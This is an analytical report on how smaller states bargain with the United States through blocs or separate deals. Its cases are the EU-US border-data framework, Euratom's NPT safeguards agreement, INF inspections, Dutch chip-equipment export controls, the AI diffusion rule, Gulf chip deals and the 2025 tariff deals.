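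The EU has built a partial alternative. Since August 2026, its electronic-evidence regulation has allowed a court or prosecutor in one member state to send orders to a service provider's establishment or representative in another. Providers normally have ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. American law can still prevent a company from disclosing the content of messages, so the regulation does not replace an agreement with the United States. But the EU could impose it without Washington's consent on companies that serve the European market, which no small member could easily have done alone.

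### Border-screening data

The United States first sought border-screening data through offers to individual states. In a document described in Statewatch (2022), DHS offered foreign partners "scalable, reliable, and rapid" bilateral sharing of fingerprints and personal details. Some EU members accepted early. The preamble to a later draft of the EU framework mentions existing partnerships with them.

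Statewatch's *US searching for “security threats” in European data* reports on a document showing that the other governments had no fundamental problem with American access to national databases. They were more concerned about the legal route and the terms. Statewatch's *EU prepares to give US direct access to police and immigration databases* notes that in 2024 Belgium, which then chaired the Council, questioned whether EU law allowed the proposed exchange. By agreeing to one framework, the governments also avoided defending their own legal limits one at a time.

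#### How a search would work

The finished framework, as Biometric Update describes it, divides a search into stages.

1. An American border or visa official finds a reason to think that a traveller could pose a serious risk. This can come from doubts about a passport, existing intelligence or a risk profile based on past cases. The official must also search American records.

2. The official sends the traveller's identity details or fingerprints to the database of a member state with which the traveller has a link. A photograph of the face cannot be used for the search.

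3. If there is a match, the system confirms it and returns basic identity details, perhaps with a photograph. It does not release the underlying police or immigration file.

4. The authority holding the file assesses whether the match relates to a relevant risk. The Americans may then ask for more, but a person must approve the release under the terms of the national agreement.

European officials would have corresponding access to American records. If the United States refused to share information about its own citizens, the European side could withhold information about EU citizens. This gives a member state a reciprocal right that it might have struggled to obtain alone, though the value of that right depends on how much the state's officials use it.

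#### Floors and national choices

The table shows which protections are common to all participating members and which each government settles for itself.

| Subject | Common rule | National choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a search | A serious and genuine risk, plus a link to the country searched | Detailed procedures |
| Databases | The agreement must name them | Which systems to open |
| Number of searches | There must be a maximum, based partly on travel and reciprocity | The actual number |
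| Further information | A person must assess its release | Categories of data and conditions |
| Retention | No longer than necessary, with a review at least yearly | The exact period |
| Transfer to a third country | The authority that supplied the data must consent | Whether to consent |

A small member with few technical staff may benefit most from the fixed rules on searches. Its right to choose databases is less valuable if the United States says its choices are too narrow for visa-free travel. Tothemaonline's *Ταξίδι στις ΗΠΑ χωρίς βίζα για τους Κύπριους;* stresses that right to readers in Cyprus. Cyprus wants to join the visa-waiver programme, so it may be under more pressure to agree than a country that already belongs.

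The common rules changed during the talks. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Framework Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (2026), which the lead negotiators had accepted by April, required only a "genuine" risk, but the final text requires the risk to be serious as well. The draft also called for periodic reviews of how long authorities keep data, and the final text requires these at least once a year. Governments saw the draft in April and campaigners obtained it in May, so the bloc had time to improve it, although the public record does not show who secured each change.

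Other protections were weaker than the Commission first proposed. Its July 2025 recommendation would have banned transfers from the United States to third countries, but the final text allows them with consent. The Commission also wanted to prohibit serious decisions based solely on automated processing. Biometric Update reports that the framework permits such decisions if domestic law authorises them and provides safeguards, including the possibility of human intervention. The members themselves may have weakened some of these protections, because they revised the Commission's recommendation before talks began.

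Data retention could become a serious legal problem. The Commission originally wanted data kept after a traveller's departure only where there was objective evidence of a continuing risk, much as the Court of Justice had required in the Canadian passenger-data case, but the final text omits that language. EDRi (2026) argues that the draft leaked in May breached EU data-protection law, and Statewatch's *EU-US data exchange proposal in conflict with EU laws* reaches a similar conclusion. Both organisations campaign against this kind of surveillance, and the final text is somewhat stricter than that draft. Still, an annulment could leave members to renegotiate under the threat of losing visa-free travel, as happened with airline data.

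#### Recourse and freedom to leave

The April draft gives states little recourse if the partner breaks its promises. Disputes go to consultations and cannot be taken to a national or international tribunal. If there is a serious breach, the EU or the United States can suspend the framework after consultations and 20 days' notice. A small member state cannot suspend the framework on its own, so it needs either the EU's support or a suspension clause in its own agreement.

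The draft requires national agreements to allow suspension if visa-free travel ends, so that a member does not have to keep giving access to its records after losing the benefit it received in return. Ending the whole framework takes about a year.

The draft also permits other information sharing outside its scope, provided it complies with the law. A government could therefore make a side deal offering more police cooperation than its neighbours do, while still following every common rule on border searches. This may help a state with unusual security concerns, but Washington could cite the extra offer when it negotiates with the next member.

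Individuals have a right to seek access to their data, correction of it and judicial remedies, though each side decides what form these take. Biometric Update notes that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had asked for access to American courts regardless of citizenship. The April draft does not expressly guarantee this. A non-European living in Lisbon whose file is in a Portuguese database could therefore have weaker protection in the United States than a Portuguese neighbour.

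#### Late 2026

The Commission sent the finished framework to the Council on 10 September. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026) explains that the Council first decides whether to sign the agreement, and the Parliament must consent before it can be formally concluded. The Commission proposed applying the agreement provisionally from signature so that members could begin or finish their national agreements without waiting for the Parliament.

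Washington's deadline for those agreements is 31 December 2026, a date that Biometric Update's *US and Chile sign biometric border security agreement* still reported in December. The long preparation of the common position therefore left each government very little time to settle its databases and search limits with DHS. A framework with national agreements can spare members from bargaining separately over minimum terms, but it can still leave them to negotiate everything else in a rush.

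Chile is a rough comparison because it is in the visa-waiver programme and has negotiated alone. In 2023 it signed an arrangement intended to help it meet the new requirement. DHS records indicate that Chile authorised searches using national identity numbers. The American system can take such a number from an online travel application and search foreign databases automatically. Depending on the agreement and domestic law, a match can return criminal and immigration information. The EU's conditions on searches and on releasing the fuller file appear to offer better protection, but too little is public about Chile's terms to show exactly how much better.

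Britain is also outside the EU framework. The Home Office told Computer Weekly that Washington wanted to check British visa applicants' fingerprints against the national criminal database, but that negotiations were "not underway". Other small states have a group arrangement through the Caribbean Community, whose security agency signed a memorandum with DHS in July 2026. Biometric Update's *US–Caribbean security ties put biometric sharing in focus* reports that the memorandum was described as the department's first multilateral biometric agreement. DHS may therefore accept group talks when one set of rules saves it time, even with a group that lacks the EU's economic weight.

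### Evidence from case histories

The United States moved from seeking separate fingerprint agreements to seeking a common framework, which shows that a dominant partner's preference can change with circumstances. Propp suggests that the Department of Homeland Security came to value the speed of negotiating one set of conditions. If so, both sides had an interest in a common framework, which a theory of bloc bargaining as pure resistance to a strong partner does not account for.

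It is much harder to estimate how much the bloc improved the terms. Chile's agreement is an imperfect guide to what Portugal would have signed alone, because the two countries have different laws, allies and databases. Britain's electronic-evidence agreement is also an imperfect guide to what Estonia could have obtained, because British intelligence ties with the United States are unusually close. Even the EU's failure in 2009 and its success in 2026 are hard to compare, because its treaties had changed significantly and the United States was demanding much more.

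The documents that would explain a concession are often secret. In February 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) refused to release two notes on the border-data mandate because they could reveal which parts member states clearly supported. One of the notes leaked anyway, but leaks rarely include the American side's instructions or its private estimate of what would happen without a deal. A historian may see that a text became stricter without knowing whether a government threatened to block it, the Americans changed their minds, or the lawyers found a convenient wording.

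Denmark could provide better evidence of whether the EU framework helps smaller states. It belongs to the visa-waiver programme but is outside the EU framework, and the April draft includes a declaration that it may need its own agreement with the United States. Sweden and Finland face the same partner and deadline, but under the common rules. If Denmark accepted broader searches or weaker limits on later use than they did, that would be fairly strong evidence that the framework had helped them. Equal terms would be harder to interpret, because Denmark could have copied the text its neighbours negotiated.

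## Who speaks for allied states in nuclear safeguards and arms control

America's non-nuclear allies had no common negotiator in the main nuclear negotiations of the Cold War, unlike EU members in the border-data talks, whose negotiator dealt directly with Washington. The United States negotiated with the Soviet Union, and West Germany, Italy and Japan had to persuade Washington to ask for what they wanted.

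### An article left blank

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, lets the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them and forbids all other members to acquire any. The non-nuclear members must also accept *safeguards*, the accounting checks and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that civil nuclear material is not going into bombs.

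An eighteen-nation committee in Geneva was the official forum for negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its American and Soviet co-chairmen wrote the drafts. Alberque (2017) shows that they worded the first two articles so that NATO could keep its existing nuclear arrangements. They could not agree on inspections in Western Europe, so the identical drafts they submitted in August 1967 left Article III blank. A once-secret American history, which the U.S. Department of State (2018) released in full, describes how the co-chairmen tried to fill in that article and what the allies objected to.

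Some objections were commercial. France already had nuclear weapons and did not intend to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Italian officials feared that French plants would escape inspection and draw nuclear investment away from countries whose plants were inspected. An American official doubted that investors would move for this reason.

Governments also worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. The Wilson Center notes that British diplomats heard this fear in all the capitals of the European Community. Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules, and Japan's ambassador argued that checking the flow of materials should be enough. It is hard to tell how much of this was real fear and how much was bargaining. In *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, a diplomatic report of the period, a German official contradicts his ambassador's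 claim that espionage was a dead issue.

The deepest objection was to permanent inequality. An account published by the IAEA describes demands that the nuclear powers open their civil plants to inspection too if other states had to. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (1968) observed in a memorandum that the treaty would also turn West Germany's non-nuclear status into an international obligation. West German foreign minister Willy Brandt complained to US Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Bonn had already stopped insisting on safeguards for everyone.

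### How Euratom's members changed the text

Unlike Japan, five of these allies (Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) belonged with France to Euratom, the European atomic energy community founded in 1957, which had its own inspectors. Euratom also legally owned the fissionable material used for peaceful purposes in its member countries. At four Euratom facilities, even host-country officials needed Euratom's consent to inspect. American negotiators could therefore tell Moscow that inspections would not work without an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA.

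On 1 September 1967 the Soviet delegation offered a compromise that let states make agreements with the IAEA "individually or together with other States". American arms-control negotiators wanted to quickly accept something close to it. But Rusk had given Brandt assurances in May, and the State Department's European bureau warned that going ahead without the allies' consent would cause a political confrontation. Washington therefore waited two months for what its officials called a "green light" from NATO's council.

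The five used the time to agree on common principles:

1. Safeguards should apply to nuclear material, not to facilities.

2. Euratom itself would conclude the agreement with the IAEA.

3. The IAEA would verify Euratom's safeguards.

4. Existing obligations to supply nuclear fuel would continue until that agreement was ready.

5. No deadline in the treaty should weaken Euratom's position in the talks.

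The five allies could not agree on a text. Not all of them supported West Germany's draft, so the American negotiators turned the principles into treaty language themselves. When the Dutch later proposed that the five and the United States write a joint draft, Rusk refused and said he preferred to discuss the matter with each ally separately.

The argument then narrowed to word order. The American draft of 2 November required each state to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" made in accordance with the IAEA's system. A week later the Soviets suggested moving the reference to that system so that it described the safeguards instead of the agreement. John Leddy, who headed the European bureau, thought this would force Euratom to accept the IAEA's system as it stood. The arms-control negotiators disagreed and advised Rusk to take the Soviet wording. Rusk sided with Leddy, and the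 finished treaty uses the American word order.

Treaty records rarely show this clearly who wanted a phrase and who was willing to drop it. The allies kept their phrase partly because the United States had consulted them before settling its position, and partly because American officials argued on their behalf. They also had leverage over both superpowers, because a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would have achieved much less without West Germany.

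The allied states had much less success in securing equal treatment. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* traces the American safeguards agreement to the Japanese and European objections of 1967. That agreement took effect only in December 1980 and did not cover the nuclear powers' weapons.

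### The 1973 agreement

Since the treaty left the details of inspection to later talks, the five still had to protect themselves there. They did so in stages.

1. *They signed but did not ratify.* West Germany hesitated for months after the treaty talks ended, despite special American assurances, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. By the end of 1969 all five had signed, and they said they would ratify only after a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. The treaty set a deadline for such agreements, but it did not bind states that had not ratified.

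2. *They settled their own differences.* Euratom needed French consent to open the talks. France demanded exemption from Euratom's inspections in return, because it did not want the IAEA to gain influence over French plants through them.

3. *They negotiated as a group.* Talks began in November 1971 and produced an agreed text in July 1972, after seven rounds. The IAEA expected the agreement to cover more than half the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons, so it had a strong interest in a settlement too.

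4. *They concluded one agreement.* The parties, listed in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany…* (1973), are the five, Denmark and Ireland (which had just joined the Community), Euratom and the IAEA. Diplomats usually call it INFCIRC/193, after its document number. The five ratified the NPT in 1975, and the agreement took effect in 1977.

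The agreement divides the work between the two inspectorates. Plant operators report to Euratom, which checks the information and passes it to the IAEA. The two bodies plan inspections together and usually visit at the same time. IAEA inspectors do much of their routine work by observing Euratom's inspectors, but they can also take their own measurements.

Inspectors mainly compare a plant's records with the nuclear material on site. If a plant starts the month with 100 kg of enriched uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If the inspectors find 104 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for, and they have to decide whether measurement error could explain it. They can make these checks from agreed points in the plant without learning much about how its machines work. The agreement also requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets and lets governments object to individual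 inspectors. Together these rules addressed most of the complaint about espionage.

Japan had to negotiate alone. It asked for treatment equal to Euratom's and largely obtained it in its 1977 agreement, which also gives Japan's national inspectors a recognised role. A capable state outside a bloc can therefore benefit from the bloc's terms, although Japan might have found them harder to get without Euratom's precedent.

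#### Was it self-inspection?

The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, objected to verification "en famille". He said the IAEA would merely check Euratom's papers, and noted that the United States had rejected paper checks on cuts in military budgets. The American ambassador replied that several countries took part in Euratom's inspections and would want to be sure there were no loopholes. West Germany's neighbours had good reason to watch its nuclear industry closely. But Euratom's members also shared an interest in keeping inspections cheap and avoiding a scandal, so their mutual suspicion was not enough to reassure an outsider.

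Gromyko's charge describes what West Germany wanted in 1967 more accurately than what the parties signed. Adrian Fisher, one of the American negotiators, concluded that the German idea of verification would keep IAEA inspectors out of the Euratom area altogether. He told Rusk that the United States should not defend this, whatever Moscow thought. The best reply to the charge is that the 1973 agreement gives the IAEA a right to independent measurements. This causes some duplication, and in 1992 the two inspectorates agreed to share more of the work.

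### Why some states needed a separate bargain

Euratom's members obtained changes to the general rules. Other states accepted the rules only after a superpower had offered them something extra or threatened them. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) explains why the nuclear powers would use both a general treaty and separate bargains. A treaty saves them from negotiating with every state, but it offers everyone the same terms, so the terms must satisfy the most reluctant state it is meant to attract. Separate bargains avoid giving the other states more than they need to be persuaded, but take more work.

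Suppose giving up nuclear weapons costs five states 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12, and the nuclear powers must compensate each state they want to include. Each negotiation costs the nuclear powers another 3, and each state's participation is worth 10 to them.

| How the powers recruit the first four states | Compensation | Negotiating cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty for all four | 24 | 3 | 27 |
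| Four separate bargains | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| A treaty for three, plus a bargain with the fourth | 15 | 6 | 21 |

The combination costs the least. Including the fifth state would cost 15, more than its participation is worth, so the powers leave it out. In Verdier's model, they may also punish it for staying out, which makes refusal less attractive to the other states.

In the example, each of the first three states receives 3 under the treaty, so the two with the lowest costs gain. The fourth receives 6, which only covers its cost. A smaller state can therefore get a special bargain with the dominant partner and still gain less than a neighbour that only signed the treaty.

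In a bargain with the United States, South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for a bomb. The United States had threatened to stop deliveries for a reactor under construction and promised to keep American troops in South Korea.

Verdier tested part of the argument using data on whether and when 157 countries ratified the treaty. Countries with a superpower's defence guarantee ratified at a rate 71% higher than similar countries without one, while a long-running rivalry with another state lowered the rate by 41%. Countries also joined at only about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when suppliers of nuclear technology had stopped coordinating their export controls. Members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, were less likely to ratify, which Verdier could not readily explain.

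These results fit the model, but they are weaker evidence about bilateral agreements than they seem. Verdier counts NATO's guarantee as bilateral because his model has no regional level, although the allies received it through a collective treaty. He also treats the nuclear powers as one actor whose offers other states can only accept or refuse, but Euratom's members changed the offer in 1967.

### Missiles on allied soil

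The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) left allies more exposed, because the weapons under discussion were stationed, or due to be stationed, on their territory. On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, and to offer the Soviet Union talks with the United States alone on limiting such weapons.

Allied governments had influence because the United States could not deploy the missiles without their consent. West Germany did not want to be the only non-nuclear country on the continent exposed to Soviet pressure, so it insisted that at least one other accept the missiles too, and Italy agreed. NATO officials worked on both the deployment plan and the offer to negotiate before ministers adopted them. Throughout the talks, American negotiators explained their plans and heard objections in a Special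 Consultative Group of officials from the member states.

This arrangement did not always work. In July 1982, during a walk in the woods near Geneva, the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart sketched a compromise that would have cancelled the ballistic missiles intended for West Germany. Both governments rejected it, and the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, later complained that Washington had not consulted him.

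The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Allies got several things they wanted. The Soviet Union had tried to include British and French missiles in the count, but the United States refused to bargain over them, and the treaty leaves them out. Japan had opposed a draft deal that would have let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads in Asia, and the final ban was worldwide, although the United States had its own reasons for preferring a complete ban, which was easier to verify.

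West Germany owned 72 older missiles that carried American warheads, and Moscow wanted them eliminated. The United States kept them out of the text of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but in August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. Some members of his party also disliked that the treaty would ban longer-range missiles but leave the short-range ones most likely to land on German soil. By then, refusing would have meant blocking a treaty that most German voters wanted.

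#### Letting the inspectors in

The United States could agree to destroy its own missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but it needed the consent of allies such as Italy before Soviet inspectors could enter bases on their territory. Three days after the treaty was signed, the five allies hosting the missiles signed an agreement with Washington that allowed the inspections. They also exchanged notes with Moscow to give the Soviet Union their consent directly. Britain passed a law in 1988 to grant the inspectors diplomatic privileges. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which had hosted Soviet missiles, made matching arrangements for American inspectors.

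The INF Treaty limited the burden of inspections on countries that hosted missiles. Each superpower could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, falling to 10 in the last five of the 13 years, and could use no more than half of them in any one host country. But only the superpowers could inspect, so Italy had to rely on the Americans to check that the Soviet missiles aimed at it were gone. Euratom's members were better protected in this respect because their own inspectorate collected the evidence.

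The host countries' consent mattered most before the missiles arrived, but it gave them no lasting control over the INF Treaty, which removed the missiles. They had no seat on its commission for disputes and no vote on ending the treaty. When the United States accused Russia of cheating and withdrew in 2019, its NATO allies publicly supported the decision, though several had wanted more time to save the treaty.

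### Where compute differs

A country that hosts a large American-owned data centre is in some ways like a country that hosted American missiles. If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's compute, inspectors would need the host country's permission to enter. In return, the host could ask for early consultation, limits on visits, or a place for its own inspectors. But most compute is in the United States, and a state that only rents models over the internet has no site from which it could bar inspectors. Its access can also end without anyone entering the country, as it did during the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models.

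West Germany's signature was valuable in 1967 because preventing a German bomb was one of the Soviet Union's main aims. An agreement to slow the training of frontier models could achieve much of its purpose if only two home states joined, though countries that make essential chips or chip-making machines could help someone else build what it restricts. Those countries therefore have the best claim to the consultation that West Germany received.

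The missiles belonged to the government that negotiated over them, whereas private companies own most large data centres. A host state might have to protect both its citizens' data and a company's trade secrets from inspectors at the same site.

Nuclear accounting depends partly on the fact that uranium cannot be copied, so stolen material leaves a shortfall in the inventory. Inspectors can count chips in a similar way, but they cannot learn from the count what the chips are computing. A trained model is a file, and someone can steal a copy without removing the original. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would need another way to detect that theft.

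Finally, Euratom's members had time to wait. Their safeguards agreement took effect nine years after the NPT opened for signature, and their reactors kept running on American fuel in the meantime. If a group withheld its consent to an AI agreement for that long, the systems covered by the agreement would probably be obsolete.

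## Chip, compute and tariff deals since 2023

The Netherlands has one of the strongest claims of any smaller state to be consulted on AI controls. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. It is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced chips require, and Chatham House calls this a "geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Dutch. Since 2023 the government has kept control of its export licences but has had much less influence over what they must restrict.

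### The Dutch lithography controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Dutch and Japanese firms could have taken over the business that American equipment makers lost, so Washington asked both governments for similar limits. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it.

The talks mainly concerned the next-best machines after EUV, which use deep ultraviolet light and a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The Dutch government had already kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 under American pressure. Only ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan make these "immersion" machines, so if just one country had restricted them, Chinese buyers could have turned to the other's supplier. The United States therefore needed both governments, and in the bargaining models both were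 indispensable and could have demanded a lot in return.

If either received one, it has not become public. The United States had a good alternative to an agreement, because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources made in San Diego. American law can require a licence for foreign goods made with American technology, and Brookings notes that such rules already apply to some chipmaking equipment. If the Dutch had refused, they might have faced much the same restrictions, with American officials issuing the licences.

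The Dutch controls took effect in September 2023. The next 15 months showed how far the government could set its own policy:

1. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to two older ASML models that the Dutch rules did not cover, if the machines had any American content and were going to advanced Chinese factories.

2. Around the end of that year, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for newer machines. American officials had reportedly asked for the shipments to stop.

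3. In September 2024 the Dutch government put the two older models under its own licensing, so ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

4. In December 2024 the United States exempted the Netherlands and Japan from a new rule on foreign-made equipment because they had comparable controls of their own.

The Dutch regained the right to decide individual cases by adopting the American scope. This helps ASML somewhat, since it would rather deal with its own government. The company also lost less business than it might have feared. China's share of its sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, as Chinese factories stocked up on machines they could still buy.

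#### Why the EU was not at the table

The EU has a common list of sensitive exports, but national authorities issue the licences, and a member state may add items for reasons of public security. In 2023 the common list mostly followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 exporting states that works by consensus. Because Russia belongs to the group, agreement on new items became very difficult after it invaded Ukraine. National controls were therefore the quickest way for a member state to satisfy the United States.

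The understanding also gave no formal role to other European countries with a stake in the result, such as Germany, whose firm Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. Acting together, EU members might have asked for something the Netherlands was unlikely to request alone, such as unrestricted access to American AI chips for the whole EU. The EU added several advanced chip technologies to its common list only in late 2025.

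#### Later tests of Dutch leverage

In April 2025 the United States exempted chipmaking machines from its new emergency tariffs, whatever their country of origin. This helped the Dutch company ASML, though American chip factories needed the exemption at least as much. Being home to ASML did not stop President Trump from threatening the Netherlands and seven other European countries with an extra tariff over Greenland in January 2026, though he withdrew the threat within days.

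The Dutch were also vulnerable in simpler products. In September 2025 the government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips based in Nijmegen, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The United States had pressed for changes at the firm, but China's response mainly hurt Europe.

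Being home to ASML did not secure the Netherlands access to AI models either. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models also affected Dutch users, and nothing in the public record of the 2023 understanding would have given the Dutch government grounds to complain. Japan has a similar weakness despite its own strength in chip equipment. Brookings reports that Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction.

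The Dutch government had some freedom over when to join Pax Silica. It attended the launch in December 2025 without signing, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, and joined only the following June. At a Franco-Dutch meeting in Paris in December 2026, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral agreed to develop computing capacity in Europe, as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports. If built, this capacity could improve the Dutch outside option more than another concession on export controls would, although the data centres will probably need American chips for some years.

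### A quota that divided the EU

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could trade advanced AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries fell into a middle tier with quotas.

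The rule put ten EU members in the top tier: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and the Baltic states, were in the middle tier.

Each middle-tier country had a quota that let it import chips totaling 790 million units of computing performance through 2027. Nvidia's H100, then a common AI chip, counted as 15,824 units, so the quota allowed about 50,000 of them. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count toward the quota. A government could roughly double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American policy.

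Large American cloud companies had an easier route. With a general authorisation, a company from a top-tier country could place up to 7% of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country, outside the national quota. Microsoft could have expanded in Warsaw while a Polish competitor waited for a share of Poland's quota. Poland would then have had less control over who owned the data centres on its territory.

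Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day Washington announced the rule. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. The rule also conflicted in practice with the single market. EU law normally lets a distributor in Germany send goods to a customer in Poland as freely as to one in Bavaria, but the American rule would have made the Polish sale a re-export that might need a licence.

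The single-market argument could have led Washington to move all 27 EU members into the middle tier, because if chips move freely inside the EU, a smuggler needs only one member with weak enforcement. The ten favoured governments therefore risked losing their status by insisting on equal treatment, and the offer of a larger quota gave each of the other 17 a reason to approach Washington alone.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the EU's unity was never tested. The administration said the rule would have harmed American innovation and relations with the countries in the middle tier. The EU's objection may have contributed, but Nvidia had also campaigned against the rule, and President Trump was in the Gulf that week announcing chip deals that would have been hard to reconcile with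 quotas.

#### The rules that remained

Since the withdrawal, an older set of rules, last overhauled in October 2023, has governed chip sales, with amendments. Buyers in EU countries can generally import advanced AI chips without an American licence, unless their parent company is based in China or another embargoed country. Buyers in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) need a licence. The EU's members are therefore equal again, but only because the United States stopped distinguishing between them, and none of them has a treaty right to the chips.

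The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip sales to China. It imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 and later reversed course, according to Brookings. In January 2026 it began considering sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case, subject to security checks and a volume limit. Allies have faced restrictions too. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch".

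The administration has also begun to promote exports through its American AI Exports Program, which aims to offer other countries packages of chips, data centres, models and applications from US-led suppliers. According to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), the program could become an important part of how Washington deals with other governments on AI, alongside export controls that the paper calls "somewhat erratic". A package can save a small government from having to assemble its own system. But it can also make the government dependent on American law at every level of that system, so a buyer would be wise to insist on parts that it can replace separately.

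### The Gulf states buy separately

The UAE started negotiating early. In 2024 its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under assurances involving the UAE and US governments. In May 2025 the two countries announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Saudi Arabia announced chip purchases the same week.

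A draft deal reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, about a third of its yearly share under the reported draft. It authorised the same amount for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. The UAE had announced its plans to invest in America before it knew how many chips it would receive, and the US would still decide on each further licence.

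Chatham House says the UAE aligned from a position of strength because it had capital and energy that the United States wanted. The UAE did do better than it would have under the diffusion quota. But Saudi Arabia and Qatar also have capital and energy, so the United States could at least partly replace each of the three with the others, and they might have gained from negotiating together. Instead, they announced separate investment plans in 2025, including $1.4 trillion over ten years from the UAE and an initial $600 billion from Saudi Arabia. These figures do not show how much rivalry raised the price of chips, because they cover far more than AI and governments like to announce large numbers.

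The agreements gave the UAE access, but it still wanted more say in the rules. In July 2026 Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help design technology controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

### Five tariff deals from 2025

Between May and November 2025, the United States used the threat of higher tariffs to obtain commitments on investment, purchases and technology. The EU negotiated for its 27 members, while the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Japan and Malaysia negotiated separately. The Swiss deal also covered Liechtenstein.

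| Party | Headline tariff | Technology commitments | American export controls | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 15% ceiling on most goods | Intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips | Plans to adopt security requirements in line with American ones | Parliament twice paused approval of the EU's own tariff cuts in early 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 10% on top of existing duties | Separate technology deal on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power | Promises cooperation | The United States suspended the technology deal in December 2025 |
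| Switzerland | 15% ceiling, down from 39% | No chip purchase; firms to invest $200 billion in the United States | Promises cooperation | The binding agreement was still under negotiation when the court ruled |
| Japan | 15% ceiling | $550 billion for American projects, including chips and AI; a separate technology memorandum | Promises cooperation; already had its 2023 equipment controls | Japan continued with the investments after the court ruling |
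| Malaysia | 19% | To consult Washington before some digital trade agreements; no ban on rare-earth exports to the United States | Must align with American unilateral controls and stop its firms undermining them | Trade minister declared the agreement void in March 2026 |

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind all five headline rates. Within days the administration replaced them with a temporary surcharge, initially 10%, on most imports from nearly every country. Britain had negotiated a lower rate than its neighbours, but for a short time nearly every other country faced a similar one.

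The ruling did not affect tariffs on cars and steel, which are imposed under a national-security law. The EU and Japan had obtained a 15% ceiling on car tariffs, against 25% for most countries, so their deals still had some value. Malaysia exports few cars to the United States and so had less to gain from such a ceiling. A smaller state should therefore ask which law supports each concession it receives.

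#### What bloc size did and did not change

Population size does not explain the headline tariff rates. Switzerland, with nine million people, ended with the same 15% rate as the EU, which has about 450 million. Britain got a lower rate than both. It was the first to sign, and it had been due to face only the minimum rate of 10% from the start because the United States already had a goods trade surplus with it.

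The investment pledges differed more. European companies were expected to invest an extra $600 billion in the United States by 2028, about 3% of the EU's annual output. Japan's pledge was about 14% of its annual output, and Switzerland's about a fifth. Japan's pledge was also stricter. The American president chooses the projects, state-backed Japanese institutions help finance them, and the United States may raise tariffs if Japan declines to pay. The European Commission, by contrast, cannot order companies to invest.

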